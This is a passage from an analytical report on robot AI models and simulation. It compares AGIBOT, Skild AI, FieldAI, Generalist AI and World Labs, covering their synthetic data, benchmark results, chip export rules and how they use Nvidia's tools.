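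A person can record movements in these scenes by steering the virtual robot with a virtual-reality headset. For simpler tasks, the software works alone. It proposes several ways to grasp an object, tries one, and restores the scene's earlier state if the grasp fails. AGIBOT has used these methods to make more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data covering 200 tasks.

Genie Sim can also generate and grade tests automatically. A language model writes instructions, and a vision-language model judges from the images whether the robot followed them. This saves a great deal of human work, although the vision-language model can misread an image. The model being tested runs separately and exchanges images and commands with the simulator over a network, so AGIBOT can use Genie Sim with GR00T, GO-1 or π0.5.

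#### Does the synthetic data work?

Yin and colleagues trained π0.5 on different amounts of real and synthetic data, then tested each version 50 times per task on a physical G1. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over four tasks, such as picking an object by colour.

| Training data per task | Average score |
|---|---|
| 200 real recordings | 44.5 |
| 500 real recordings | 61.5 |
| 500 synthetic recordings | 47.8 |
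| 1,500 synthetic recordings | 77.5 |

A synthetic recording was less useful than a real one, but training on three times as many gave a better result. That makes synthetic data worthwhile if a computer can make the extra thousand recordings overnight. On four other tasks, including sorting fruit and handing over a bag of chips, the models trained on synthetic data had no advantage, averaging 88 against 89 for those trained on real data.

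### ACoT-VLA compared with GR00T N1.7

Yin and colleagues also used Genie Sim to compare ACoT-VLA with GR00T N1.7 and the two Physical Intelligence models. They post-trained all four on synthetic data for the tasks, then ran them on a simulated G2. The results are task scores from 0 to 1, not success rates.

| Test | ACoT-VLA | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
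| Coping with changed conditions | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Difficult handling | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

AGIBOT's model beat GR00T in all four tests. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to find the right object or place. For example, AGIBOT's model scored 0.81 at picking an object by its position, and GR00T scored 0.55.

ACoT-VLA's lead in difficult handling is much less convincing, because most of it comes from one of the ten tasks, holding a pot with both hands. ACoT-VLA scored 0.45 on that task and GR00T scored 0.11. Without that task, the two averages would be almost equal. GR00T was far better at opening a door, scoring 0.90 against 0.55.

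In the test of changed conditions, rewording the instruction or changing the background made little difference to either model. Moving the camera cut ACoT-VLA's score from 0.76 to 0.50 and GR00T's from 0.65 to 0.45, and starting the arms in a different position lowered the scores by a similar amount. If a factory camera were knocked out of place, the robot could lose about a third of its performance.

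This ranking is tentative because AGIBOT's researchers designed the tests, made the training data and ran a model from their own company, which they presumably knew best how to train. GR00T may be sensitive to how it is trained. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports that the previous version needed more careful tuning than its predecessor to avoid learning its examples too narrowly.

The evidence for the simulator's accuracy is also limited. Yin and colleagues found that simulated scores closely matched physical ones (R² = 0.93), but all 16 points in that comparison came from one model, π0.5, on the older G1. They show that the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones and good training data from bad, but not that it ranks different models correctly or works as well for the G2.

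None of the four models would be ready to sort parcels. In a single round of package sorting, π0.5 scored 0.51, ACoT-VLA 0.28 and GR00T 0.20. When they had to keep sorting, π0.5 fell to 0.10 and the other three scored zero.

### AGIBOT's recordings inside GR00T

Nvidia trains GR00T partly on data from AGIBOT, which is testing the model. The clearest figures are for the first version. According to *GR00T N1*, the Alpha edition of AgiBot World supplied 1,979 of the 3,289 hours of real-robot recordings, or 60%. It made up 24% of all the training data, which also included human video and simulation.

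Nvidia used the larger Beta edition for N1.5. N1.6 kept that data and added "several thousand hours" of new teleoperation from four kinds of robot, including AGIBOT's G1. Nvidia shows the mixture as a chart but doesn't give the hours for each robot, so AGIBOT's share of the training data is less certain for N1.6 than for N1.

AGIBOT's operators recorded the Alpha and Beta editions. It is unclear who made the additional G1 recordings for N1.6. Nvidia tested the model on a physical G1, so it could have made some of those recordings itself.

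Nvidia didn't have to record roughly 2,000 hours of data itself, which would take one operator about a year of full-time work, not counting breaks or failed attempts. AGIBOT gets a model already trained on data from its robot's arms and cameras, which therefore probably needs fewer examples for each new task. AGIBOT's customers get the same benefit if they use GR00T themselves. But any competitor can download GR00T too, and some of what the model learned from AGIBOT's robots will carry over to theirs.

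However, AGIBOT's data is becoming less important to Nvidia. *SCAP* lists 2,344 hours for the Beta edition. Even if Nvidia used all of them to train GR00T 2, they would make up 10% of that model's teleoperation data and about half a percent of all its training data.

### Production and customers in 2026

AGIBOT makes robots much faster than the American companies. In 2023 it had built six prototypes. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that the company finished its 15,000th robot on 28 June, less than three months after its 10,000th. The 20,000th followed on 24 September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026), which makes an average of 57 robots a day over the summer.

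The market research firm IDC counted more than 8,600 AGIBOT shipments in the first half of 2026, about 35% of humanoid shipments worldwide (Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026)). A report on AGIBOT's October innovation event gave a later figure of 43%, but IDC's is better to use because the 43% has no named source.

Revenue in the same six months was nearly 2 billion yuan, or roughly $280 million, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). Even if all of it came from selling robots, the average price would be only about $33,000. Agility charged one investor $210,000 per robot, though AGIBOT's total includes simpler and cheaper machines than Agility's Digit.

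Many of these robots entertain or inform people. More than 300 work at Chimelong Spaceship, an indoor theme park in Zhuhai. Others greet hotel guests, explain products in shops or direct traffic. A robot can do much of this with speech software and preset movements, without a model that can handle unfamiliar objects.

Factory work is a smaller but more relevant part of the business. The 15,000th robot was a G2 for Hprose's plant in Nanchang. AGIBOT had first sent a G2 there the previous December to practise loading and unloading, and then connected it to the production line. Six months passed between the first test and that delivery, which gives some idea of how long even a simple factory job takes to set up. Peng also mentioned work on production lines in October but, in Gasgoo's account, did not connect it with GR00T.

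AGIBOT executives called 2026 the first year of real deployment in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The company has since proposed "Worken", a better measure than shipments. It combines the number of active robots, the hours they work on their own and how much they produce in that time, so a robot standing in a showroom would add nothing. AGIBOT is trying the measure at several sites, including Chimelong and Shangri-La hotels. If it published the totals, readers could compare it with Agility, which reports operating hours.

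### Which Nvidia chips AGIBOT can buy

AGIBOT needs Nvidia chips inside its robots and in the data centres that train its models. US export rules affect the data-centre chips far more than the ones in the robots.

#### Inside the robot

AGIBOT's *Comprehensive Performance Upgrade* announced that the G2 would use Jetson Thor, and Nvidia (2026) listed AGIBOT among Thor's adopters in January. Both companies confirm the adoption, so the evidence is stronger than for Figure. AGIBOT expects the battery to last 10–15% longer on equally complex tasks than with Orin, Nvidia's previous robot computer. That would mean the whole robot uses about 9–13% less power, though AGIBOT may use some of the saving to run larger models.

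Thor also makes GR00T more practical. Nvidia measured 10.7 predictions a second for N1.7 with one camera on Thor, and 4.6 on Orin. Older AGIBOT robots with Orin could still run the model but would react more slowly.

The US Commerce Department's rules of October 2023 explain why a Chinese company can buy such a powerful computer. They give each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

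A chip that scores 4,800 or more comes under the controls whatever its purpose. Lower limits apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres. The score excludes the extra speed gained from skipping zeros, so Thor is rated at 1,035 trillion four-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,140. Thor is therefore under the 4,800 limit, but a successor 16% faster would reach it.

Nvidia evidently considers Thor suitable for Chinese robots, since it put a Thor in its research humanoid with Unitree (2026). But Commerce can also add an individual company to its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it almost any American technology. If Commerce listed AGIBOT, suppliers would need a licence to sell it Thor, regardless of Thor's score.

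Price may be a more immediate concern. At the new list price of $4,999, a Thor module would cost about 15% of AGIBOT's average revenue per robot. A robot that greets guests in a hotel lobby could use a much cheaper computer.

#### In the data centre

The situation is more complicated for training processors because both governments restrict them and the rules have changed several times. In 2025, Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower processor Nvidia designed for China, then agreed a few months later to grant licences. The table separates the main measures up to January 2026 from proposals at that date.

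| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for the most powerful AI processors | In force since October 2022 | Keeps Nvidia's newest processors out of China |
| US case-by-case review for the H200 | In force since January 2026 | Allows some sales of an older processor |
| Chinese pressure to avoid Nvidia processors | Official guidance, reported in 2025 | Discourages purchases that the US permits |
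| Remote Access Security Act | Bill, passed by the US House in January 2026 | Would extend controls to renting processors abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, introduced in 2025 | Would require location checks on exported chips |

The Chinese guidance mainly targeted large internet companies and state-funded data centres. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had told big technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. AGIBOT was not the obvious target, but it could be affected if it rents computers from one of those firms.

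These restrictions slow the training of robot models but don't prevent it, because the models are small. Nvidia's model card for N1.7 includes an energy estimate based on 256 of its GB200-generation GPUs running for five days. Each is about 17 times as fast as an H20 at the usual 16-bit calculations, so AGIBOT could do a similar amount of training on 256 H20s in roughly 12 weeks, if it could keep them all in use. A company that waited 12 weeks for each experiment would fall behind one that waited five days.

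Downloading GR00T avoids this problem. Nvidia has already done the expensive training on processors that AGIBOT can't freely buy, and the chip controls don't stop a Chinese company from using the published model. Post-training takes a single GPU. This could give AGIBOT a reason to keep GR00T as an option even while its own model scores higher.

#### Chinese alternatives

It is unclear which processors AGIBOT uses to train its models. Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese option. AGIBOT could move ACoT-VLA or GO-1 to Ascend by adapting the training code, as Chinese AI companies have done with much larger models. Moving GR00T would be harder, because Nvidia supports it only on Nvidia hardware.

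Genie Sim would be the hardest part to move. Isaac Sim needs Nvidia GPUs with special circuits for ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through a scene. Huawei's processors can't run it, and neither can Nvidia's H20 and H200, which lack those circuits. AGIBOT therefore needs RTX graphics cards, such as the model that Chinese regulators told technology firms not to buy. Its object library uses OpenUSD, an open file format, so AGIBOT could move the shapes to another simulator. But it would have to rebuild the software that connects them to Isaac Sim and repeat its comparisons with physical robots.

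D-Robotics, a spin-off from the Chinese car-chip designer Horizon Robotics, sells computers that can run AI models on board robots. AGIBOT could use them first in robots that do simple jobs and don't need GR00T, and keep Thor for the G2.

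## Skild AI, FieldAI and Generalist AI: one robot brain for many machines

Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2023, wants one model, the Skild Brain, to control other companies' machines, whether they have legs, wheels or only arms. FieldAI and Generalist AI are also building general robot brains. Figure, by contrast, trains Helix for its own humanoid, and AGIBOT tests its models on its own robots. Nvidia lists Skild AI, FieldAI and Generalist AI as users of its tools, although each sells a product that does the same job as Nvidia's GR00T.

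### Training on 100,000 invented robots

Developers usually train a walking controller for one robot. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) compares this to memorising the answers to a test. When a motor jams or a leg breaks, the memorised gait is useless. Skild instead trains one network on so many bodies that it can't memorise a gait for each and has to infer which body it is controlling as that body moves.

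Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, explain how Skild did this for walking. Deepak Pathak is the company's co-founder and chief executive. Their method has four steps:

1. A program invents about 100,000 robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. It varies the order of the joints, the weight, the strength of the motors' response and how far each joint can bend. It doesn't copy the measurements of any robot on the market.
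2. All the robots share one long list of joints, which covers most legged machines. A robot without ankles ignores the ankle commands, so a single network can control every body.
3. The network learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching a requested speed and turning rate.
4. Each robot gets several attempts in the same body. If it falls, it starts again with the fall still in the network's memory.

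Training then maximises the reward from all the attempts together:

R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ

where R₁ is the reward from the first attempt and Rₖ the reward from the last. A fall on the first attempt costs little if it helps the robot walk on the second and third. A controller that trains on one attempt at a time gains nothing by remembering how it fell.

The network never receives a description of the robot's body. Fifty times a second it gets new sensor readings, which it can compare with the commands it has just sent. If it sends a command to straighten the left knee, a heavy leg moves slowly and a locked knee doesn't move at all. If the leg ends in a wheel, the whole robot may roll away. Each response fits some of the bodies from training better than others, and the network adjusts its next commands accordingly.

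This takes a long memory. Most walking controllers use only the last few hundred milliseconds, which is enough to detect a slippery floor but not to identify the robot's body. Skild's network is a Transformer-XL, which stores past steps in blocks and lets each layer use information from one block further back. With six layers and blocks of 128 steps, it can use up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

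The researchers also examined the network's internal values while it controlled four different humanoids in 4,096 simulated runs. During the first second, the values were much the same for all four. By five seconds, they had separated into a distinct cluster for each robot.

### Unfamiliar and damaged robots

Liu and colleagues tested the network on simulated versions of ten real robots it had not trained on, in 1,000 environments each. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance to its goal. The last column is for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, which was the hardest for Skild's network to control at first.

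| Controller | Average, ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skild's network, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Skild's network, five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Network with the robot's measurements but a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of memory network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Separate controller trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Recent experience was more useful than a list of measurements. The older network, a GRU, is closely related to the LSTM in Agility's controller. But Agility's LSTM has to handle only one body, so the GRU's poor result here doesn't count against Agility's design.

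Skild then put the same network on four physical robots from Unitree and damaged or altered some of them:

- With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds.
- When the researchers locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to step. It went back to rolling when they unlocked them.
- With its lower legs cut off, a robot stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then found that it could move by swinging its thighs widely. A figure caption in the same paper gives the time as "tens of seconds".
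- A four-legged robot that had to stand on its hind legs, without ankle motors, failed at first and walked steadily on its third attempt.

These results are remarkable because the network had never controlled these robots. But Liu and colleagues describe the physical tests individually and do not report how many attempts each took or how often the robot failed to recover, so only the simulated scores can be treated as rates.

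Training also took about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for one robot, though that is very little for each of the 100,000 bodies. The researchers had to design the program that generates the robots, and they acknowledge that doing this for other kinds of task would be hard. Generating everything a robot might have to pick up in a kitchen, for example, is much harder than generating legs of many shapes.

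### The figure of 60–80%

In its customer story *Skild AI*, Nvidia credits the Skild Brain with "60%–80% task performance within hours of data collection". The figure appears in a passage about humanoids in Pittsburgh that walked through parks and up fire escapes and did "complex manipulation tasks".

Nvidia doesn't list the tasks, the robots or the number of attempts. "Task performance" could mean finished tasks or partial credit, and "hours" could mean hours of recordings or elapsed time. The range is also wide, since a robot at 60% fails twice as often as one at 80%. Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes is lower but much stronger evidence, because Figure published 420 trials and the rules for scoring them.

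The same story mentions a tenfold cut in the total cost of ownership, because the Skild Brain can control robots costing $4,000 to $15,000, whereas a customised system costs $250,000 or more. Nvidia doesn't show how it calculated the saving. A cheap robot could easily cost more overall than an expensive one if a person had to intervene several times an hour.

### Learning a task from one video

The 60–80% figure assumes that someone collects data for each new task. Skild's newest model, S1, introduced in August 2026, is meant to remove most of that work. An operator records one video of the job, and the robot attempts it without further training.

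S1 adapts to different tasks roughly as the walking network adapts to different bodies. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, each training example includes a demonstration, which may come from another room, camera angle or body. The network gets no written instruction, so to predict the right movements it has to infer the person's goal and the robot's progress from the demonstration. Skild calls this in-context learning, the term used when a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

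In one test, the robot started potting a plant 11 minutes after the team began recording a person doing the job. S1 also cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit, none of which it had trained on. Some of these jobs take ten minutes. When a video showed a watering can but only a cup of water was available, the robot used the cup.

Skild also trained two versions on the same data with the same design and computing, prompting one with videos and the other with written instructions. With 1,000 hours of data, written instructions worked better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video version succeeded at 66% of steps in unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for the written-instruction version. Because only the type of prompt differed, this is good evidence that a video conveys a new task better than written instructions do.

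The 66% success rate is weaker evidence that S1 can finish a job alone, because it counts individual steps, and a person corrected each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. If steps fail independently and nobody helps, a robot with that rate would complete a ten-step job less than 2% of the time. S1 may do better in practice because it sometimes retries a failed step. Mossalgue, in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, also concludes that reliable completion remains uncertain.

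Skild estimates that one video is worth about 380 teleoperated demonstrations, which Nvidia says could take a person 50 to 100 hours to record. More demonstrations still helped, and the version that used written instructions reached 86% after further training on 2,000 of them. A factory that does the same job for a year would probably want the 2,000 demonstrations, while a workshop whose jobs change daily might prefer the video.

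The scores come from Skild's own sets of tasks, and its post doesn't give the number of tasks or trials, or the model's size. Certification could also be a problem, because nobody can test in advance every job a customer might film. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, notes that from 2027 Europe will regulate models that learn tasks outside their training.

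### What Skild takes from Nvidia and what it builds

Nvidia's March announcement covers Skild's use of Cosmos and Isaac in half a sentence. Later accounts are much more specific:

| Nvidia tool | Use at Skild |
|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | Reinforcement learning with thousands of simulated robots |
| Isaac Sim | Generating data and testing unusual situations |
| Newton | Calculating forces and contact during assembly |
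| Cosmos Transfer | Changing the lighting and surroundings in existing data |
| Other Cosmos tools | Describing, labelling and filtering video |
| TensorRT | Making the finished model run faster on the robot |

Skild confirms much of this. Pathak names Isaac Lab and Cosmos in a statement for Nvidia's customer story, and Skild's own posts mention Nvidia's computing and Isaac Sim. The evidence is stronger than for Figure, because only Nvidia has reported that Figure uses Isaac and Cosmos.

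Isaac Lab and Cosmos help with different problems. Skild's robots practise in Isaac Lab, while Cosmos Transfer varies recorded scenes for models that rely on cameras. Liu and colleagues describe no camera input for the walking network, so Cosmos would have added little.

Skild developed the networks, the program that invents robots, and the method of training S1 on demonstrations. It also collects its own data and spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar on collection. The technology and data would remain useful if Skild changed simulators, though its virtual scenes might not.

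#### A century of football

Skild AI showed in September 2026 that a humanoid can learn football through long practice in Isaac Sim, playing against recent versions of itself (*Physical Self-Play*, 2026). The opponent improves whenever the player does, so the matches never become too easy.

After a few simulated months, the player could barely walk. It took about two simulated decades to learn to stand up after a fall, and later learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years, Skild transferred the network to a physical humanoid and filmed it playing.

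Skild first trained the player on drills based on human movement, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026). Skild's post describes scoring as the model's only objective, but that applies only to the self-play stage. The post doesn't report any match results. The film shows that the skills transferred to a real robot, but not how well it plays.

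### Simulating a tight fit

To save time, many simulators wrap each object in a simplified shell with no hollows. In an assembly task, this shell would cover a socket's opening, so the simulated plug could not go in.

Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* explains how Skild avoids this when it trains robots to assemble racks of GPUs. Skild takes the exact shapes from the engineers' design files and has Newton turn each into a signed distance field. For any point x near a part, the field gives

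φ(x) = the distance from x to the nearest surface, negative inside the part

If a point on the plug has a negative value in the socket's field, the two parts overlap and the simulator has to push them apart. This also works for hollow parts, because the field is positive inside the opening.

To simulate the push, Skild uses hydroelastic contact, which spreads pressure over the whole area where two parts meet and raises it where they press together more deeply. A simple simulator applies forces at a few separate points. With hydroelastic contact, the simulated plug resists twisting as a real one would, and it tilts if its left edge is jammed harder than its right, so the robot can learn to correct the tilt before it forces the connector.

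Nvidia and Skild are working on a new solver for solid objects in contact. This is difficult because each contact force affects all the others. When two fingers hold a metal bar in a slot, pushing at one contact changes the pressure at the rest, so the solver has to find forces that are consistent across all the contacts. It has to do this many times a second for thousands of simulated robots.

Skild presented its work at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026. Docca lists the company among the partners helping to bring Nvidia's advances to other roboticists, and links to a Skild post on STEEL. The jobs site Simplify describes STEEL as a solver for rigid objects, built on Newton to speed up robot training. STEEL very likely came from work Nvidia announced in September, when it said that Nvidia and Skild were developing solvers for touching and gripping solid objects and would add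 them to Newton.

The speedup that Nvidia reported for Isaac Lab 3.0 at the same conference doesn't show how much STEEL contributes.

Skild is now helping build a tool that Nvidia offers to everyone, including Skild's competitors. In return, Nvidia's engineers work on simulating the kind of contact that Skild's factory customers need. Because Newton is open source, Skild could also keep using the solver if it stopped using Isaac Lab.

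### The Foxconn project

In Skild's best-known factory project, Foxconn uses two-armed robots to assemble Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the computers that house Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Skild supplies the model that controls the arms, and Nvidia supplies Skild with simulation software and training processors.

In the one workflow Nvidia describes, the robot installs a busbar (a metal bar that carries power) and a limit block, then fastens 16 screws. It has to keep track of which screws it has fastened and adapt if a part has moved. Foxconn presumably uses two arms so that one can hold a part while the other works on it.

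The project suits simulation unusually well because the parts are rigid and identical, and Nvidia has exact designs for them. A program can also check whether a screw is in place and reward the robot when it is. The rack-assembly training in Newton is probably for this project, although Nvidia attributes it only to Skild's "industrial end-users".

Nvidia doesn't give a success rate, a cycle time or the number of robots. If the robot handled each of the 18 parts and screws correctly 99% of the time, about one system in six would have a fault. To get 95% of systems right on the first attempt, it would need to handle each one correctly 99.7% of the time.

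It is also unclear how far the project has progressed. In March, Skild AI (2026) announced that its technology was "to be shipped" to production sites, including the Foxconn project. In August, Skild wrote that S1 was already at work with commercial partners. In September, Nvidia wrote that the three companies "are deploying" Skild's technology, but that same month Crow (2026) reported in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* that Skild had tested S1 at Nvidia's factory in Houston and planned to deploy it by 2027. Perhaps an earlier version of the Skild Brain is on the production line while S1 is still in trials. The published accounts establish that a demonstration worked, but not that a robot routinely assembles computers.

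Nvidia is not a fully independent judge of the project, because it has invested in Skild and benefits if the project sells more of its tools. But it would suffer if badly fitted parts got into its computers, so a permanent order would be stronger evidence than a demonstration. Foxconn has not committed to Skild alone, since it is also using GR00T 2 for server manufacturing.

### ABB, Universal Robots and Skild's revenue

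In March, Skild announced partnerships with the robot makers ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots. Customers already own many of these companies' machines, so Skild could sell them a new AI model without persuading them to buy a new robot. In *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026), Skild says it wants to avoid programming each task separately.

Nvidia gives no sites, dates or numbers of robots for these partnerships, and it reports no results. For now, Skild has access to ABB's robots but no exclusive right to supply their software. ABB is also working with other developers, including WORKR, which is adding its own AI platform to ABB's robots for small manufacturers, according to the same March release.

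Skild's overall sales are growing quickly. In September, ten months after its first commercial deployment, it reached a revenue run rate of $100 million a year and had more than 60 deployment partnerships. A run rate scales up a recent period to a full year, so Skild has not necessarily earned $100 million yet. Even so, the rate is far above Agility's 2025 revenue of $1.78 million.

Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reports that Skild has hundreds of robots running in factories. Even with 900 robots, Skild's revenue run rate would be about $111,000 a year per robot, more than Agility plans to charge for renting a complete Digit. So some of the revenue probably comes from engineering work, equipment or robots outside factories. A revenue breakdown would show whether customers are paying for a general robot brain or for a large team that sets up each job.

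Investors are betting that one robot brain can run many machines. *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) puts Skild AI's total funding at nearly $1.7 billion. Tutova gives the company's valuation as $14 billion, which is 140 times its run rate.

### FieldAI: the same tools, much less evidence

In March, Nvidia said that FieldAI, a Californian company, and Skild use Cosmos for data and Isaac for validation. Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse* also lists both as users of its Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, a template for a system that filters data, creates variations with Cosmos and checks the results. FieldAI can access the blueprint through Microsoft's cloud service. In November, Docca listed FieldAI among Nvidia's partners at the robotics conference.

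All of these statements come from Nvidia, and the ones from March don't specify a robot, an amount of data or a result. Nvidia may also have left things out, since it mentioned only validation for Skild too, and Skild clearly trains in Isaac as well. FieldAI could also be training there, or it could just be running a few tests before each release. Appearing beside Skild in the announcement doesn't show that FieldAI depends on Nvidia's tools as much as Skild does.

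### Generalist AI: 270,000 hours of real work

Generalist AI has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its November 2025 *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real handling of objects. Thousands of robots and recording devices collected the data in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and if it merely kept up that pace, it would have about 830,000 hours by now.

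These recordings include the movements as well as the images. Generalist AI found that it could predict the benefit of more data with a simple formula:

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action on a task, D is the number of recorded movements in the general training data, and D꜀ and α are constants measured for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and using ten times as much would cut it by about 21%. The company can use this to estimate whether another million recordings are worth their cost.

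Models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data increased, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. The variety and quality of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes its task, so Generalist AI also tested physical robots in blind comparisons. Models with more general training succeeded more often. Some had only 5.6 hours of recordings for their tasks. The best models, which reached a 99% success rate in certain cases, combined all the general data with more than 550 hours of task recordings. Like Skild's 86%, this result suggests that a robot still needs a lot of training on a particular job to become reliable.

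Generalist AI's use of Nvidia's robot tools is slight. It is only exploring Cosmos and could stop without changing how it trains its models.

### How far can simulation replace real data?

Nvidia argues that real-world data is "no longer the moat", meaning that a company can't keep its lead just by owning recordings. Skild AI used to argue similarly. It wrote in *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* that robots would need trillions of examples and that real recordings could not supply them in the near future. It planned to train mainly on simulation and internet video, then add real data for each customer's job.

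The amounts support this argument at first sight. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours are equal to about 31 years, while Nvidia credits Skild with a thousand years of simulated experience within days. But an hour in which a simulated robot walks over random ground is no substitute for an hour in which someone peels potatoes. Skild's own assessment of the sources, from August 2026, takes this into account:

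| Source | Similarity to the working robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

These ratings are Skild's judgements, not measurements, but its low rating for the variety of simulated data is telling because the company has invested so much in simulation. Skild now calls relying on one data source short-sighted, and it trains S1 on human video, glove recordings, teleoperation and simulation.

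For walking, simulation can replace nearly all real data. Skild trained its walking network on invented robots, and the network then controlled physical ones. Agility's controller also moved from simulation to its Digit robot without further training.

Factory assembly may be the next case. The shapes of the parts are known exactly and the result is easy to check, but small errors in modeling friction or flexibility can keep a connector from going in. A success rate from the Foxconn line would be the best evidence so far of how well such training transfers.

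Housework is much harder to simulate because someone has to model every soft, sticky or half-empty object. Figure and Generalist AI report steady gains from more real data. AGIBOT's mixed results with synthetic recordings suggest that simulation can still help with some simple handling tasks.

Neither Generalist AI nor Skild has compared real and simulated data at the same cost. Generalist AI varied the amount of real data, and Skild varied the total number of hours without separating the sources. A fair comparison would train the same model twice on the same budget, once with real recordings alone and once with part of the money spent on simulation, and then test both versions on physical robots.

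The two companies also disagree about what general training is for. Skild cites a 2026 paper, co-written by Pathak, in which a model trained from scratch on enough recordings of one task matched a general model that had been given further training. The paper concludes that the main purpose of general training is to let a robot learn from one or a few examples. Generalist AI got its best results by combining general training with large amounts of task data. If Skild is right, customers with one unchanging job have little reason to pay for a general brain.

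### Competing with GR00T

A robot maker or factory owner could choose Skild, FieldAI, Generalist AI or GR00T for much the same work. GR00T, which is free, is also improving at what Skild is best known for, learning a new task from a single example. GR00T 2 averaged 71% on 50 unfamiliar tasks after post-training on one demonstration of each, while Skild's S1 succeeded at 66% of steps after seeing one video, without any post-training. The tests were too different to rank the models, but Nvidia and Skild both promise customers that a new job will need very little data.

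Nvidia's researchers are also working on the method behind S1. They were finalists for a best-paper award at the November conference with RoboTTT, a robot model that can use about a thousand times as much recent experience as leading models without slowing down. Skild considers RoboTTT and a 2026 model from Generalist AI its closest rivals in learning from a demonstration, but argues that both mainly handle short tasks or tasks already covered in their training.

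Nvidia gives away its GR00T model, so Skild has to offer something beyond a downloadable model to charge for its own. Its 60 partnerships suggest that it is partly selling the work of getting a robot running in a particular factory. The partnerships could also improve Skild's model, because Nvidia says Skild can learn from its deployments where customers agree. Generalist AI's advantage is its recordings, which nobody can reproduce with a faster simulator. Much less is publicly known about what FieldAI offers that GR00T does not.

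## World Labs: generated 3D worlds tested in Isaac Sim

Building a detailed virtual kitchen for a simulated robot to practise in can take weeks by hand. World Labs, a San Francisco company that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, generates virtual environments like this automatically. It doesn't make robots, and Nvidia's March announcement doesn't describe it as developing a robot brain. In November 2026 it became part of AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs.

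World Labs released its first product, Marble, in November 2025. Marble turns text, images, video or a rough 3D layout into a scene that a user can move through.

### How Marble stores a room

Marble records a scene's appearance as Gaussian splats, which are millions of small, soft-edged blobs. Each has a position, colour, transparency, orientation and thickness, as Huxiu's *李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026) explains. To draw a view, software sorts the blobs along each line of sight from nearest to farthest and blends their colours:

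C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here C is the colour of one pixel, c₁ is the colour of the nearest blob and α₁ is its opacity, from 0 to 1. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. A blob behind it with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%.

The splats stay in place when the camera moves, so the room looks consistent from every angle. But they aren't solid, so a simulated robot would drive through a cupboard made only of splats. Marble therefore exports a second file, a mesh of triangles that approximates the room's surfaces. The physics engine uses the mesh to calculate collisions.

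### From a photograph to a robot test

Suppose a developer has a photograph of a kitchen and wants to test whether a robot arm can pick up a mug there. Two tutorials cover most of the work: Nvidia's guide to using Marble with Isaac Sim, and *LeIsaac × Marble* by Lightwheel, which makes simulated objects and tests for robots.

| Step | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the kitchen | Marble creates the whole room | Chooses a clear photo and inspects the result |
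| Export it | Marble writes the splats and the collision mesh | Downloads both files |
| Convert it | An Nvidia script rewrites the splats for Isaac Sim | Installs and runs the script |
| Align it | Isaac Sim displays both files | Sets the scale, floor height and rotation |
| Add the robot and mug | The physics engine calculates contact | Places them and sets or checks mass and friction |
| Run the policy | Isaac Sim supplies camera images and moves the joints | Defines the task and what counts as success |

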